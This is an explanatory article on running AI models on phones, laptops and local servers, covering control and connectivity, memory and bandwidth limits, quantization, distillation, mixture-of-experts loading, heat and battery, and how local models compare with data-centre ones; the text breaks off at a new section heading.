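# Running AI models on devices and at the network edge, and the problem of systems that are always present

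## What does it mean to run an AI model at the edge?

Edge AI means running artificial intelligence models on or near the devices that people use, such as phones, laptops, glasses, vehicles and office servers, instead of in a provider's data centre. Most people know AI as a remote service. They type into a website or an app, and a company's computers elsewhere work out the answer and send it back over the internet. Broadly, edge AI covers models running anywhere outside a central data centre, but some engineers define it more narrowly. Reddi, in *Generative AI at the Edge*, puts servers on a company's own premises in a class between cloud and edge, and adds another class for microcontrollers, small chips that may have only a few megabytes of memory.

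An AI model is a very large mathematical function. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), turns the tokens into numbers, and combines them with millions or billions of fixed numbers called weights. The developer finds the weights in training, by adjusting them repeatedly until the function predicts its training text well. For large models, training is the step that needs a data centre full of specialised chips. The developer then saves the weights in a file. Running the finished model is called inference. The function gives every possible next token a score, and a program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the function again until the answer is complete.

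Anyone with the model file, a program to run it and enough memory can produce answers, regardless of who owns the computer. The file can be small. Google released the Gemma 4 family of models in April 2026. The smallest version takes up about 1.3 gigabytes in compressed form and runs on a phone with 6 gigabytes of memory, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 puts free agentic AI on your phone*.

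### One request in three places

Suppose that someone receives a long message from a clinic and taps "summarise".

If the model runs in a data centre, the app sends the text over an encrypted connection to the provider, whose machines run the model and return the summary. The app's maker and the model's provider can both read the message, and subcontractors may handle it too. OpenAI relies on the network company Cloudflare to decrypt requests to its American and European addresses. The provider usually also keeps a record. By default, OpenAI logs all use of its API (the interface through which other companies' software calls its models), and the logs may include the prompt, the response and the output of automated classifiers. It keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI considers it necessary to prevent harm. Business customers can apply to have their content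 excluded from these logs, but OpenAI still retains an image for manual review if a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material in it. With ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, the employer's administrators decide how long employees' conversations are kept.

Providers keep such records partly because a single request may look harmless. Someone might ask about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another, and only the two together suggest an attack. Anthropic therefore requires 30 days of retention for businesses that use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI instead uses automated checks that look for patterns across requests and send the company a narrow warning signal without the underlying text. A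 hosted provider can also train the model to decline requests, place hidden instructions ahead of the user's text, block the answer with a filter or close the account. *AI Goes Off the Grid* (2025), a preprint on the governance of local AI, notes that the provider can also fix a weakness as soon as it finds one.

A model can also run on a server in the user's own office. Ollama, for example, is a program that downloads and runs open-weight models (models whose weights the developer has published). By default it accepts requests only from the machine on which it is installed, so an operator who wants to serve colleagues has to open it to the network, which Ollama's documentation explains how to do. Ollama's *Privacy Policy* (2026) states that the company does not see prompts that people run locally, although it does process those they send to its cloud-hosted models. The person best placed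 to read the clinic's message is now whoever runs the server, perhaps the user's own IT department. That person can log every request, add a filter or shut the server down, and the model's developer can do none of these things. The developer's only remaining influence is the model's trained tendency to decline certain requests, which an operator with modest equipment can train away.

On a recent Android phone, a request to summarize a message may go to Gemini Nano, Google's small model for mobile devices. The messaging app sends the text to AICore, a system service that applies safety filters to the input, runs the model, filters the output and returns the summary. According to Google's developer page, *Gemini Nano*, AICore isolates each request, stores no record of the input or output, and has no direct access to the internet. These are Google's statements about its own software, and they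 cover only AICore. The messaging app has both the message and the summary, and AICore does not prevent it from storing them, according to *Gemini Nano on device*, the published account of a talk by two Google employees (Muntenescu and Gaymond, 2026). Google also writes the rules for refusing requests, which the phone then applies. As of August 2026, for example, the system refused requests from any app that called the model while another app was on the screen.

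The text may still leave the phone. Shi (2026), in *Top AI on Android updates for building intelligent experiences from Google I/O*, describes four settings an app's developer can choose from: prefer the device, prefer the cloud, use only the device, or use only the cloud. Under both "prefer" settings, the clinic's message can end up in a data centre, and the button looks the same to the user. When an audience member asked Muntenescu and Gaymond whether the assistant on an Asus phone answered from the phone or from a server, Muntenescu could only say she expected it was a server.

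### Vendor-managed, user-run and embedded models

Place, then, is a poor guide to control. A better one is who decides which weights a device runs, and under what rules.

With a vendor-managed model, a platform company decides which version runs on the device and when to replace it. Google, for example, picks the version of Gemini Nano, delivers it through the operating system and replaces it in the background. All apps that use the model share one copy. Google's *About Android AICore* explains that storage use can rise during an update because the phone keeps the old version alongside the new one for up to three days, so that it can revert if the update fails.

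When users run a model themselves, the person who downloaded the weights controls it. Gemma 4 is a current example. Shrivastava's *Google unveils Gemma 4 open models that can run on smartphones, PC* reports that Google released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use, change and redistribute it. It also reports that anyone can download the weights from public repositories and run the smaller versions offline on a phone or a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Google has no part in what users do with the model after they download it, and if they retrain it or remove its refusals, nobody outside learns of it.

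An embedded model comes inside a product, and the product's maker decides where the computing happens. Networks that listen for a spoken keyword already run on microcontrollers. For generative models, most of Reddi's examples are still hypothetical, such as an endoscope that summarises its observations for the surgeon during a procedure. He names one product that people can buy, the Ray-Ban Meta glasses, and argues that such glasses must process camera input on the device if other people are to accept them. This is an argument about how the glasses should work. Meta decides whether the computing actually happens in the frame, on a paired phone or on a server, and the wearer has little say.

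The boundaries between vendor-managed, user-run and embedded models are not perfectly sharp. An Android developer can ship an app with its own model instead of using Gemini Nano, and such an app behaves much like an embedded product, since its maker chooses the model and has to test it on each type of phone. But control differs more between these three categories than between device and cloud. McCullough (2026) announced in *Gemma 4* that Gemma 4 is the base for the next generation of Gemini Nano. Two closely related models could therefore sit on the same phone, and Google could replace Gemini Nano overnight but could not change Gemma 4. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from early 2025, is so large that it needs several servers in a data centre, yet any company with the hardware can host it without DeepSeek's involvement.

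### Five degrees of connection

A company also needs a connection to the machine running a model to control it, so it may have the right to update the model and still be unable to do so. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) sorts deployments into five connectivity regimes, labeled C0 to C4.

| Regime | Connection | Where inference happens | How updates arrive |
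|---|---|---|---|
| C0, cloud-connected | Permanent broadband link to the cloud | In the cloud, or split between cloud and device | Continuously, from the provider |
| C1, edge-assisted | Cloud within reach, but delay or privacy favours local computing | Locally, with cloud fallback (a server takes over what the local model cannot handle) | Through frequent synchronisation |
| C2, offline-capable | Works offline and connects periodically | Locally | In scheduled windows |
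| C3, disconnected with controlled updates | No routine two-way connection | Locally | As signed files, over controlled channels or portable media |
| C4, air-gapped | No physical connection to outside networks | Locally, with everything installed in advance | By hand, after verification |

The authors present the scheme as their own proposal, not an established standard. Both work for securagen.ai, a company that sells software in this field. The levels don't measure connectivity alone, because C0 and C1 may have identical connections and differ only in where the model runs. The scheme is useful for showing how the risks change between levels. In C0 and C1 the main worry is data leaking out over the network, while in C3 and C4 it is harm brought in by a tampered update, an infected memory stick or a dishonest insider. The information available to the model also goes stale as the gaps between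 updates grow.

A phone that runs Gemini Nano with cloud fallback belongs in C1. A maintenance assistant on a ship that synchronises in port would be C2. The regimes and the kinds of deployment are separate classifications. A laptop running Gemma 4 may be on a fast home connection all day, but Google still cannot change the model on it because the owner never gave Google a channel to do so.

### Why people run models locally

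The first reason Reddi gives for running a model locally is response time. A local model avoids the trip to a distant data centre and back, which matters for a robot or for glasses that label what the wearer is looking at. This saves time only if the device is fast enough. When Feretzakis and Papaspyridis ran question-answering on a Raspberry Pi 5, a model with 3 billion weights took a median of 22 seconds per question and one with 7 billion took 50 seconds. Most of that time went to processing the question and the accompanying passages before the answer began. At those speeds, many people would get a faster answer from a remote server.

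Local inference has no fee per request, but somebody has to buy the hardware, and on a phone it uses battery charge. Gaymond said that using the model 10 or 20 times a day is no concern, but running it continuously drains the battery fairly quickly.

A firmer advantage is that the model can work without a connection. Connections are unreliable on ships, at remote installations and in disaster areas, and a phone in flight mode can still summarise a message. *AI Goes Off the Grid* acknowledges that this matters less as coverage spreads, even to aeroplanes. But Feretzakis and Papaspyridis point out that a user who is offline cannot check a fluent but wrong answer against anything else.

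Confidentiality is probably the strongest reason for hospitals and law firms to run models locally. Researchers have used local models to anonymise radiology reports without having to send patient data to an outside company. When lawyers use a hosted service, the provider's log of their prompts could expose privileged communications or even weaken the claim to privilege in court.

The remaining reason is independence from the provider, which may raise prices, withdraw a model, or refuse requests so broadly that it blocks legitimate teaching or political organising. A user-run model frees its user from these risks, but a vendor-managed model provides very little independence because the company that installed it can still change it. Its benefits are privacy and offline use.

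### How many devices

In April 2026 McCullough put the number of devices on which Gemini Nano is available at over 140 million. The figure counts devices that can use the model, whether or not anyone uses it. It also doesn't describe the newest version, Gemini Nano 4. On 28 August 2026, Android Authority's *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?* (2026) found only seven phones on Google's list for that version, all of them recent Pixel models or Samsung foldables. Older and simpler models are much more widespread. Gaymond gave a figure of more than a billion devices for models that read text in photographs or recognise objects.

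User-run models are harder to count. According to The Decoder, Google reports over 400 million downloads of the Gemma family since its first generation, but one person may download several versions and delete them all, and a single download can end up on a thousand machines. Embedded models may eventually outnumber both. Reddi expects more than 50 billion edge devices by 2030, but that forecast covers all kinds of connected devices and gives little indication of how many will run a generative model.

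This spread creates two problems. First, the provider can no longer see how people use the model and, in many cases, can no longer intervene. Google gives up most of its view of individual requests with Gemini Nano but can still update the model. With Gemma 4 it gives up both, which leaves no data for the checks across conversations that OpenAI and Anthropic now consider essential for their strongest models. Second, a model on a device can be present all the time. Glasses, cars and background services go wherever their owners go, unlike a website that people visit and leave, and they may sense or act without being asked. Bystanders come within range of systems they did not choose, and owners come to rely on functions they notice only when those functions stop. Battery life still limits constant operation on phones, but it limits cars and plugged-in cameras far less.

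## How is a large model made to run on a phone or laptop?

A phone can keep a model in two places. Its storage, made of flash chips, is large and holds its contents when the power is off. Its working memory (DRAM) is smaller and many times faster. A program that runs a model normally copies all the weights from storage into working memory before it starts, so the size of the weights largely decides whether a device can run the model at all. That size follows from a short formula:

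bytes for the weights = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers commonly release models with 16 bits per weight. At 16 bits, a model with 3 billion weights takes 6 GB, half the memory of a 12 GB phone, which must also hold the operating system and open apps. The same model takes 1.5 GB at 4 bits per weight and 0.75 GB at 2 bits.

The program also has to store a record of the text so far. Before it produces the next token, a language model compares the current token with all the earlier ones. For this, most layers of the model compute two lists of numbers for every token: a key, which determines how relevant the token is to later ones, and a value, which is the information it passes on. Computing them afresh for each new token would be wasteful, so the program keeps them in what engineers call the key-value cache:

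bytes for the cache = 2 × layers × key-value heads × dimension of each head × bytes per value × tokens

The 2 stands for one key and one value, and the heads are parallel copies of the comparison within a layer. In a model with 32 layers, 8 key-value heads of dimension 128, and 16-bit (2-byte) values, each token adds 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB. A long article of 8,192 tokens needs 1 GiB (a gibibyte, about 7% more than a gigabyte).

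In a small model, the cache can take more memory than the weights. Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a Chinese open-weight model, has 28 layers and 2 key-value heads of dimension 128, so its cache takes 28 KiB per token. At the model's maximum text length of 32,768 tokens, the cache would take 896 MiB, more than the weights take at 4 bits. Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Inference at the Edge*, limited the model to 2,048 tokens when they tested it on phones. Designers also shrink the cache by having some parts of the network share one, as in the phone model with about 3 billion weights described in Apple's technical report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025).

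### Why memory speed limits the answer

A model handles a request in two phases. First it processes the prompt, and because all the prompt's tokens are available at once, the chip can fetch a weight from memory and use it for many tokens. The speed of this phase depends mainly on how much arithmetic the chip can do. Then the model writes its answer one token at a time. As *Cacheable by Design?* (2026) explains, each of these steps reads the active weights once and does little arithmetic with them, so the processor spends most of its time waiting for memory. This gives an upper limit:

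tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The table applies the limit to a phone and to Apple's M4 Max laptop chip, which has a bandwidth of 546 GB per second. It assumes 60 GB per second for the phone, a plausible round figure for a recent expensive one. The table leaves out the cache.

| Model | Bytes read per token | Phone, 60 GB/s | M4 Max, 546 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights, 16 bits | 6 GB | 10 tokens/s | 91 tokens/s |
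| 3 billion weights, 4 bits | 1.5 GB | 40 tokens/s | 364 tokens/s |
| 3 billion weights, 2 bits | 0.75 GB | 80 tokens/s | 728 tokens/s |
| 70 billion weights, 4 bits | 35 GB | does not fit | 16 tokens/s |

People read about 5 to 10 tokens per second, according to Android Authority's *I tested Google's upcoming Gemini Nano 4* (2026). Even the 70-billion-weight model would be fast enough for that on the laptop, if the laptop has enough memory. Long texts lower the speed limit because the chip must also read the cache for every token. For a model with 8 billion weights at 4 bits (4 GB), a full 1 GiB cache lowers the phone's limit from 15 to about 12 tokens per second.

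Real devices stay well below these limits. Qwen 2.5 1.5B at 4 bits takes up about 0.75 GB, so a phone with a memory bandwidth of 60 GB per second could write at most 80 tokens per second. Tummalapalli and colleagues' figures for an iPhone 16 Pro imply about 40 tokens per second at the start of their test. A chip's advertised arithmetic speed is an even poorer guide to how fast it will write. Tummalapalli and colleagues also tested the Hailo-10H, an accelerator for small computers that its maker rates at 40 trillion operations per second. It wrote 6.9 tokens per second, and they attribute this mainly to its memory.

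To get faster answers from the same chip, an engineer has to reduce the number of bytes the chip reads per token. Quantization does this by storing each weight in fewer bits, and sparse activation does it by using fewer of the weights. Distillation helps indirectly, by making a small model good enough to replace a larger one.

### Quantization

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest of a small set of permitted values. Four bits can represent 16 values, and two bits can represent only 4. Suppose a group of four weights ranges from −0.40 to 0.50, and the program spaces the permitted values evenly across that range. The values are 0.06 apart with four bits and 0.30 apart with two.

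| Original weight | Stored at 4 bits | Value the model uses | Stored at 2 bits | Value the model uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.40 | 0 | −0.40 | 0 | −0.40 |
| 0.03 | 7 | 0.02 | 1 | −0.10 |
| 0.33 | 12 | 0.32 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 15 | 0.50 | 3 | 0.50 |

A model multiplies its weights by incoming numbers and adds up the results. If all four incoming numbers are 1, the original weights give 0.46, the 4-bit version gives 0.44 and the 2-bit version gives 0.20. One weight also changes sign at 2 bits. In a real layer with thousands of weights, many, but not all, of the errors cancel.

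Precision depends on the range of the weights as much as on the number of bits. If the largest weight in the group were 5.0 instead of 0.50, the 4-bit steps would be 0.36 apart and the small weights would lose most of their detail. Programs therefore divide the weights into small groups and store a separate range for each, which takes some extra space. Shams (2026), in *Paging the Experts*, examined a public "4-bit" version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with about 35 billion weights. This version uses groups of 64 weights, and storing two 16-bit numbers per group brings the actual size to about 4.5 bits per weight. At exactly 4 bits the model would take 17.5 GB, but its text part takes 19.5 GB.

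Rounding a trained model's weights to 4 bits each usually does little damage to its ability to predict text. At 2 bits the errors are much larger, so developers use quantization-aware training, in which the model makes its predictions with rounded weights and its mistakes reflect the rounding errors. The training program keeps a more precise copy of each weight, adjusts that copy to reduce the mistakes, and rounds it again for the next step. Over many steps, the weights come to compensate for one another's rounding errors. Apple used this method to reduce its 2025 phone model to 2 bits per weight, so the weights take up roughly 0.75 GB.

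A good average score doesn't guarantee that every behaviour survives compression, and refusals of harmful requests are one behaviour that it might alter.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a small model (the student) on the outputs of a large one (the teacher). The student may learn from the teacher's finished answers or from the scores the teacher gives to every possible next token. The scores are more informative because they show which other tokens would have been nearly as good, while ordinary training text shows only the token that came next.

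Apple's current models are an example. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) quotes Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president for AI, who said that Apple refined its models using outputs from Google's largest Gemini models. Apple's phones therefore run Apple's own weights rather than Gemini's.

The gain from distillation can be uneven. Hou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models*, cut a larger model down to 3 billion weights and then distilled a 12-billion-weight teacher into it. Compared with a 3-billion-weight model that had no teacher, the distilled model averaged 37.7% against 34.3% on coding tests, but only 32.7% against 31.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems. On a test of planning which software tools to use, it scored lower, at 17.5% against 25.2%. The experiment combines cutting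 with distillation, so it doesn't show which of the two caused the lower score.

### Using part of the model for each token

Even after quantization or distillation, a model still reads all its weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them. The largest part of each layer is split into many blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3-235B has 235 billion weights but uses only about 22 billion, called the active parameters, for any one token. The number of active parameters limits how fast the model can run, but the device must still store all the weights.

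This works well in a data centre, where all the experts fit in fast memory, but they may not fit on a personal computer. The 4-bit version of Qwen3-235B takes 134 GB, and the desktop machine in *Cacheable by Design?* could hold about 40 GB of it in the memory of its processor and graphics card. The rest had to stay on the solid-state drive, which had about 1/180 of the bandwidth of the graphics card's memory.

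Engineers have tried for some years to run models too large for memory by reading them from storage. Apple researchers described a method in *LLM in a flash* (2023) for models up to twice the size of working memory. It keeps recently used parts of the model in memory in case the next token needs them too. It also arranges the file so that the device can read long continuous stretches, because flash chips read these faster than scattered pieces. Later experiments have gone far beyond that size. *DeepInfer-Mac* (2026) reports running a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with 748.5 billion weights, on a MacBook Air with 24 GB of memory. The model takes up 337.6 GiB of storage, but only 7.6 GiB has to stay in memory. For each token, the laptop needs 240 of the model's 15,360 experts, or one in 64.

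A model can fit in this way and still be too slow to use. Shams ran the 4-bit Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on an iPhone 17 Pro Max. The model has 40 layers with 256 experts each, and every token passes through 8 experts per layer, 320 in total. Each expert takes about 1.7 MiB, so generating a token can require reading up to 540 MiB of expert weights from flash. The program's memory use peaked at about 1.9 to 2.7 GiB, a small fraction of the model's size, but it generated only about 1.8 to 3.2 tokens per second, which is slower than people read.

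A cache of recently used experts helped less than one might expect. Shams replayed the expert choices recorded on the phone for five prompts. A 512 MiB cache that discarded the least recently used expert never contained the one the model needed. Before returning to a given expert in a given layer, the model used at least 312 others, and the cache could hold only 303. A 576 MiB cache, which could hold 341, contained the needed expert 39% of the time. Even choosing which experts to discard with perfect knowledge of future choices would have achieved only 57%.

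Long prompts reduce the saving from sparse activation. When a model processes a whole prompt at once, its tokens can together activate nearly every expert (*EStream*, 2026). If each token chose 8 of 256 experts at random, a 100-token prompt would use about 96% of them. Real choices are less scattered, but the saving still shrinks quickly as prompts get longer. Shams's program avoids loading everything at once by processing the prompt one token at a time, so it reads about as slowly as it writes. At 2 to 3 tokens per second, it would need about 5.5 to 8.5 minutes to read a 1,000-token message before starting to summarize it.

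### Apple's AFM 3 Core Advanced

In June 2026 Apple announced AFM 3 Core Advanced, a model designed around this problem. It has 20 billion weights and uses between 1 and 4 billion at a time. It is the larger of two on-device models in a family of five. The smaller one, AFM 3 Core, has 3 billion weights and uses all of them for every token. The other three models run on servers under Apple's Private Cloud Compute system. According to the article *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, Core Advanced was due in autumn 2026 on Macs and on the iPhone 17 Pro, iPhone 17 Pro Max and iPhone Air.

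Apple keeps the full model in flash storage. When a request arrives, a small block of the network uses the prompt to select a set of experts. The device loads these into working memory and joins them to the experts that every request uses. The result works like an ordinary small model. It generates many tokens with the same experts before the selection is updated because, according to Apple, flash is too slow to change experts for every token.

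A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the model uses 3 billion weights at 2 bits each, 0.75 GB in total, and a third of them (0.25 GB) depend on the request. Suppose also that flash delivers 3 GB per second, working memory delivers 60 GB per second, and the phone doesn't load and compute at the same time.

- Reading 0.75 GB from working memory takes 12.5 milliseconds per token. With no swapping at all, the limit is 80 tokens per second.
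- Loading 0.25 GB from flash takes 83 milliseconds. If the device does this for every token, each token takes about 96 milliseconds and the limit falls to about 10 tokens per second.
- If the device swaps experts once every 32 tokens, the loading adds only 2.6 milliseconds per token, and the limit is about 66 tokens per second.

The flash speed in this example may be too high. In Shams's slowest short test, the iPhone took 13.6 seconds to read 17 GB of experts and do the computing, or about 1.25 GB per second overall.

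The method comes from Hou and colleagues, most of whom worked at Apple. A separate small model, with about 300 million weights, reads the prompt and scores the rows and columns in the main model's layers. The system keeps the highest-scoring ones and leaves out the rest. The researchers trained the two models together. In the first stage, they divided long texts into chunks and used each chunk to select the weights for predicting the next one, so the small model learned which weights were likely to help with what came next.

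In tests, a 9-billion-weight model cut to 3 billion for each prompt averaged 42.0% on coding, compared with 34.3% for an ordinary 3-billion-weight model and 44.2% for the full model. Prompts on similar subjects activated similar sets of weights. Those about mathematics and physics shared many weights, while those about history and law activated others. Choosing one set of weights for a whole task, based on an instruction such as "You are an expert Python programmer", reduced accuracy very little.

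Their speed results are less informative about phones. Choosing and loading the weights added only about 0.1 seconds per request, but they measured this on data-centre-style graphics processors, not on a phone reading from flash. They also trained the system to select weights using only the first message of a conversation. If someone asked for a recipe and then for help with a tax form, the weights selected for the recipe could be poorly suited to the form. Apple's version selects weights again as it writes, which should reduce this problem but requires more reading from flash.

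Apple promised a technical report with benchmark results for later that summer. In *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, Simon (2026) noted on 25 October 2026 that Apple had still not published a Core Advanced model card, the usual summary of what a model is and how it performs. He compiled his own by monitoring which files his MacBook Pro read, how much memory it used and how much power it drew. These are one person's measurements on one laptop, and a phone may behave differently.

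Simon found a 4.95 GB file that he says holds the 20 billion weights of Apple's model, which is almost exactly 2 bits per weight. The Mac chose new experts about every 32 tokens. Two seconds after a long request, the model and its separate safety models were using 2.0 GiB of memory, including 0.7 GiB for the safety models. An open model of the same class, which loads all its weights, used about 15 GiB. On 20 mathematics problems, Apple's model used about a third as much energy as the most efficient open version he tried, but it was the least accurate of the four models.

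He also found a companion model of only about 9 MiB, whose name suggests that it predicts a few tokens ahead. The main model can check several predictions in one pass over its weights, so each correct prediction saves a pass. Keeping the same experts for many tokens should make this more effective, because all the predictions can be checked with the weights already in memory.

The number of active weights also varies with the task. Apple's new synthetic voices and dictation, for example, use 1 billion active weights. A feature that someone uses all day can therefore read a quarter as much memory per token as the most demanding feature, and Apple doesn't have to install a separate model for it.

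### Gemma 4 and Gemini Nano 4

Google has taken a more conventional approach, offering two versions of Gemma 4 for phones, E2B and E4B. In April 2026, Android Authority tested previews of Gemini Nano 4 Fast, which is built on E2B, and Gemini Nano 4 Full, which is built on E4B.

Android Authority gives file sizes of 4.2 GB for E2B and 5.9 GB for E4B, and considers the models suited to phones with 12 GB of memory or more. The names stand for roughly 2 and 4 billion "effective" parameters. Dividing the file sizes by these counts gives about 17 bits per weight for E2B and 12 for E4B. Google is unlikely to use such different precision for two versions of the same model, so the files probably contain many weights that the names don't count. A buyer therefore can't tell from the name alone whether a model will fit. The Decoder's much lower figure of 1.3 GB for the smallest Gemma 4 is for a compressed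 version. Google's announcement gives no memory requirement for Nano 4.

In Android Authority's test on a Pixel 10 Pro XL, Nano 4 Fast averaged 19.1 tokens per second, compared with 9.6 for the older Nano 3. Nano 4 Full averaged 5.3, with some answers as slow as 2. The tester estimated these speeds from the number of characters in each answer. Google claims the new model is up to four times as fast as earlier versions, but in this test Nano 4 Fast was about twice as fast as Nano 3. It also tended to write at least 50% more text for the same question, and it often finished no sooner than Nano 3.

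If Nano 4 Fast read its whole 4.2 GB file for every token, the 19 tokens per second in these results would require 80 GB per second of bandwidth, more than the 60 assumed above for a phone. The model probably reads only part of the file for each token, or comes in a more compact form.

### Heat and battery

A short test can overstate how fast a phone runs a model. A phone has no fan, so it gives off heat through its glass and metal case, and it slows its processor when it gets too warm. *EnerInfer* (2026) gives 42°C as the comfort limit for the back of a phone.

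Tummalapalli and colleagues measured the effect by asking Qwen 2.5 1.5B for a long essay 20 times in a row on each device, with a one-second pause between runs, in a room at about 22°C. The iPhone 16 Pro lost about 40% of its top speed within three essays, or less than two minutes of writing, and settled at 23.7 tokens per second, which meant about 35 seconds per essay. A Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra slowed by only about 15%, but its settled speed was lower, at around 10 tokens per second. The speed of a phone's first answer can therefore be a poor guide to its speed a few minutes later. The two phones used different software, so the figures don't show which has the better chip.

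A person would rarely create a load of twenty essays in a row, but an assistant that works in the background easily could. In the same study, a Raspberry Pi with the Hailo accelerator ran steadily at 6.9 tokens per second on under 2 watts, without slowing down. A plugged-in home device could keep that up indefinitely, if that speed is enough for its purpose.

Phones can save energy by generating text more slowly. Memory limits how fast a phone can generate text, so phones normally run their memory and AI processor at the highest frequencies. *EnerInfer* describes lower settings that cut the power use of these two parts by 44% while still producing more than 10 tokens per second. Tokens per unit of energy rose by 38%, which implies that the phone generated text about 23% more slowly, a difference few readers would notice. Google claims that Gemini Nano 4 uses up to 60% less battery than earlier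 versions, but doesn't explain how it measured this.

Even an efficient model uses a lot of power when it runs continuously. Simon measured 3.8 watts while Apple's model generated text and 4.2 watts while it processed a prompt. If a phone drew the same power, running the model constantly would drain a typical 15 watt-hour battery in less than four hours, even with nothing else switched on. This agrees with Gaymond's warning that constant use drains a phone quickly. Always-on features on phones will probably use something much smaller most of the time, such as a keyword detector, and start the large model only when they need it.

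Slowing down a hot phone doesn't necessarily save energy. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) points out that a slower phone takes longer over each answer, so it can use more energy in total even while drawing less power. The paper suggests that assistants switch to a smaller model or write shorter answers when the phone gets hot. A user might then get a worse answer to the same question on a hot day or late in a long conversation, without knowing why.

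## How much can a local model do compared with one in a data centre?

The best models that run on an expensive desktop computer answer everyday questions almost as well as those in data centres. They do clearly worse on harder reasoning, and models that run on phones do worse still. The broadest evidence comes from *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at Stanford University and the company Together AI put over a million questions to more than 20 local models and compared the results with those of larger models.

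The researchers counted a model as local if it had at most 20 billion active parameters, which is a generous definition. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, qualifies because it uses only a small part of its 120 billion weights for each token, but even at 4 bits per weight it takes up about 60 GB, too much for an ordinary laptop. They ran the models on the M4 Max chip of a Mac Studio with 128 GB of memory, on two Nvidia workstation cards and on data-centre chips from Nvidia, AMD and SambaNova. They also report iPhone tests in an appendix.

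Half a million of the questions were real ChatGPT prompts from a collection called WildChat. Another half million came from NaturalReasoning, a set of reasoning questions in fields such as mathematics and physics. The rest came from two multiple-choice tests, MMLU Pro (12,000 questions of general knowledge) and SuperGPQA (26,500 graduate-level questions). None of the questions had a follow-up.

On the multiple-choice tests, a program checked whether the model had picked the right option. For NaturalReasoning, a language model compared each answer with a reference answer. Chat prompts rarely have one correct answer, so a judge model compared the local model's reply with one from Qwen3-235B, the large open-weight model. The local model succeeded if the judge found its reply at least as good. The judge was GPT-4o according to one appendix and Qwen3-235B according to another. If it was Qwen3-235B,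 it was comparing other models' replies with its own.

### Why the headline figures differ

The study's summary gives two figures for the share of questions that local models could answer in 2025. The best single local model, GPT-OSS-120B, could answer 71.3%, up from 23.2% for its 2023 counterpart, Mixtral 8x7B. The researchers got the higher figure, 88.7%, by picking the best local model for each question after seeing all the answers, which no real system can do.

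Picking a model for each question after seeing which ones got it right raises the score a great deal when there are many models to choose from. MMLU Pro questions have ten options, so if 20 models guessed at random and independently, at least one would be right 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88% of the time. Real models do much better than chance and often make the same mistakes, so luck doesn't explain the whole rise from 71% to 89%. But part of it probably comes from correct answers that nobody could have picked out in advance.

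| Questions | Best single local model | Best closed model | Best local model for each question, with hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (WildChat) | 89.2% | 89.5% | 97.8% |
| Reasoning (NaturalReasoning) | 67.3% | 82.9% | 88.3% |
| General knowledge (MMLU Pro) | 80.3% | 87.4% | 92.4% |
| Graduate level (SuperGPQA) | 50.5% | 66.5% | 77.0% |

When models are chosen with hindsight, the local ones beat the closed ones on everything except chat. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute this to selection, since there were over 20 local models to choose from and only three closed ones. On the three sets other than chat, the closed scores also match those of a single model, GPT-5 for reasoning and Gemini 2.5 Pro for the other two. In one-to-one comparisons outside chat, the local model trails by 7 to 16 points.

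The hindsight figure is uncertain. Another table in the study gives 63.0% for NaturalReasoning, which is lower than a single local model's 67.3%, so the two tables must come from different models or different marking. Averaging 63.0% with that table's 98.4% for chat gives 80.7%, which the researchers use instead of 88.7% to estimate how much energy local models could save.

The near-tie on chat is weaker evidence than it looks. Ties count as successes, so a score of 89% means only that the judge preferred Qwen3-235B's reply 11% of the time. Qwen3-235B is also a weaker opponent than GPT-5, which scored 13 points higher on NaturalReasoning. Yet GPT-5 scored only 81.9% on chat, 7 points below GPT-OSS-120B. Few people would conclude from this that GPT-OSS-120B is the better assistant. More likely, most of these prompts are too easy to separate good models, and the judge's stylistic preferences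 decide the rest.

The rise from 23% to 71% since 2023 partly reflects bigger machines. Mixtral fits on a workstation card with 24 GB of memory, while GPT-OSS-120B needs more than twice as much. Someone still using the 24 GB card has therefore seen less progress than those figures suggest.

### Accuracy per watt and per question

The study takes its title from a measure of efficiency:

intelligence per watt = average accuracy ÷ average power in watts

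GPT-OSS-120B on the M4 Max scored 0.00418 in accuracy per watt. Its accuracy was 0.713, which implies a power draw of 0.713 ÷ 0.00418 = 171 watts. Mixtral on its 2023 card scored 0.000792, which implies 293 watts. Accuracy per watt therefore improved 5.3 times in two years, as accuracy rose by a factor of 3.1 and power draw fell by a factor of 1.7.

Data-centre chips ran the same models more efficiently. Nvidia's B200 achieved 1.4 times the accuracy per watt of the M4 Max, and SambaNova's SN40L achieved up to 1.8 times. The 1.4 figure is fragile, however, because it depends only on power: the researchers assign a given model the same accuracy on both chips. Their figures imply about 353 watts for the M4 Max and 253 for the B200. In a different test, they measured 240 watts on the M4 Max with a compressed 4-billion-weight model. At 240 watts, the M4 Max would be slightly more efficient than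 the B200.

Energy per question is a better guide because it includes the time a chip takes to answer. On this measure the B200 was 1.6 to 2.3 times as efficient as the M4 Max, and the SN40L 6.5 to 7.4 times. A busy data centre has a larger advantage than these figures show, because each chip was tested on only one question at a time. A busy chip can use each weight it reads for many users at once, while a computer with one user rarely has many questions waiting. When the B200 ran Qwen3-8B for 64 questions together, the energy per question fell from 6,449 joules to 548. The results for the M4 Max imply about 15,100 joules per question, or 28 times the B200's lower figure.

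### Sending only the hard questions to a server

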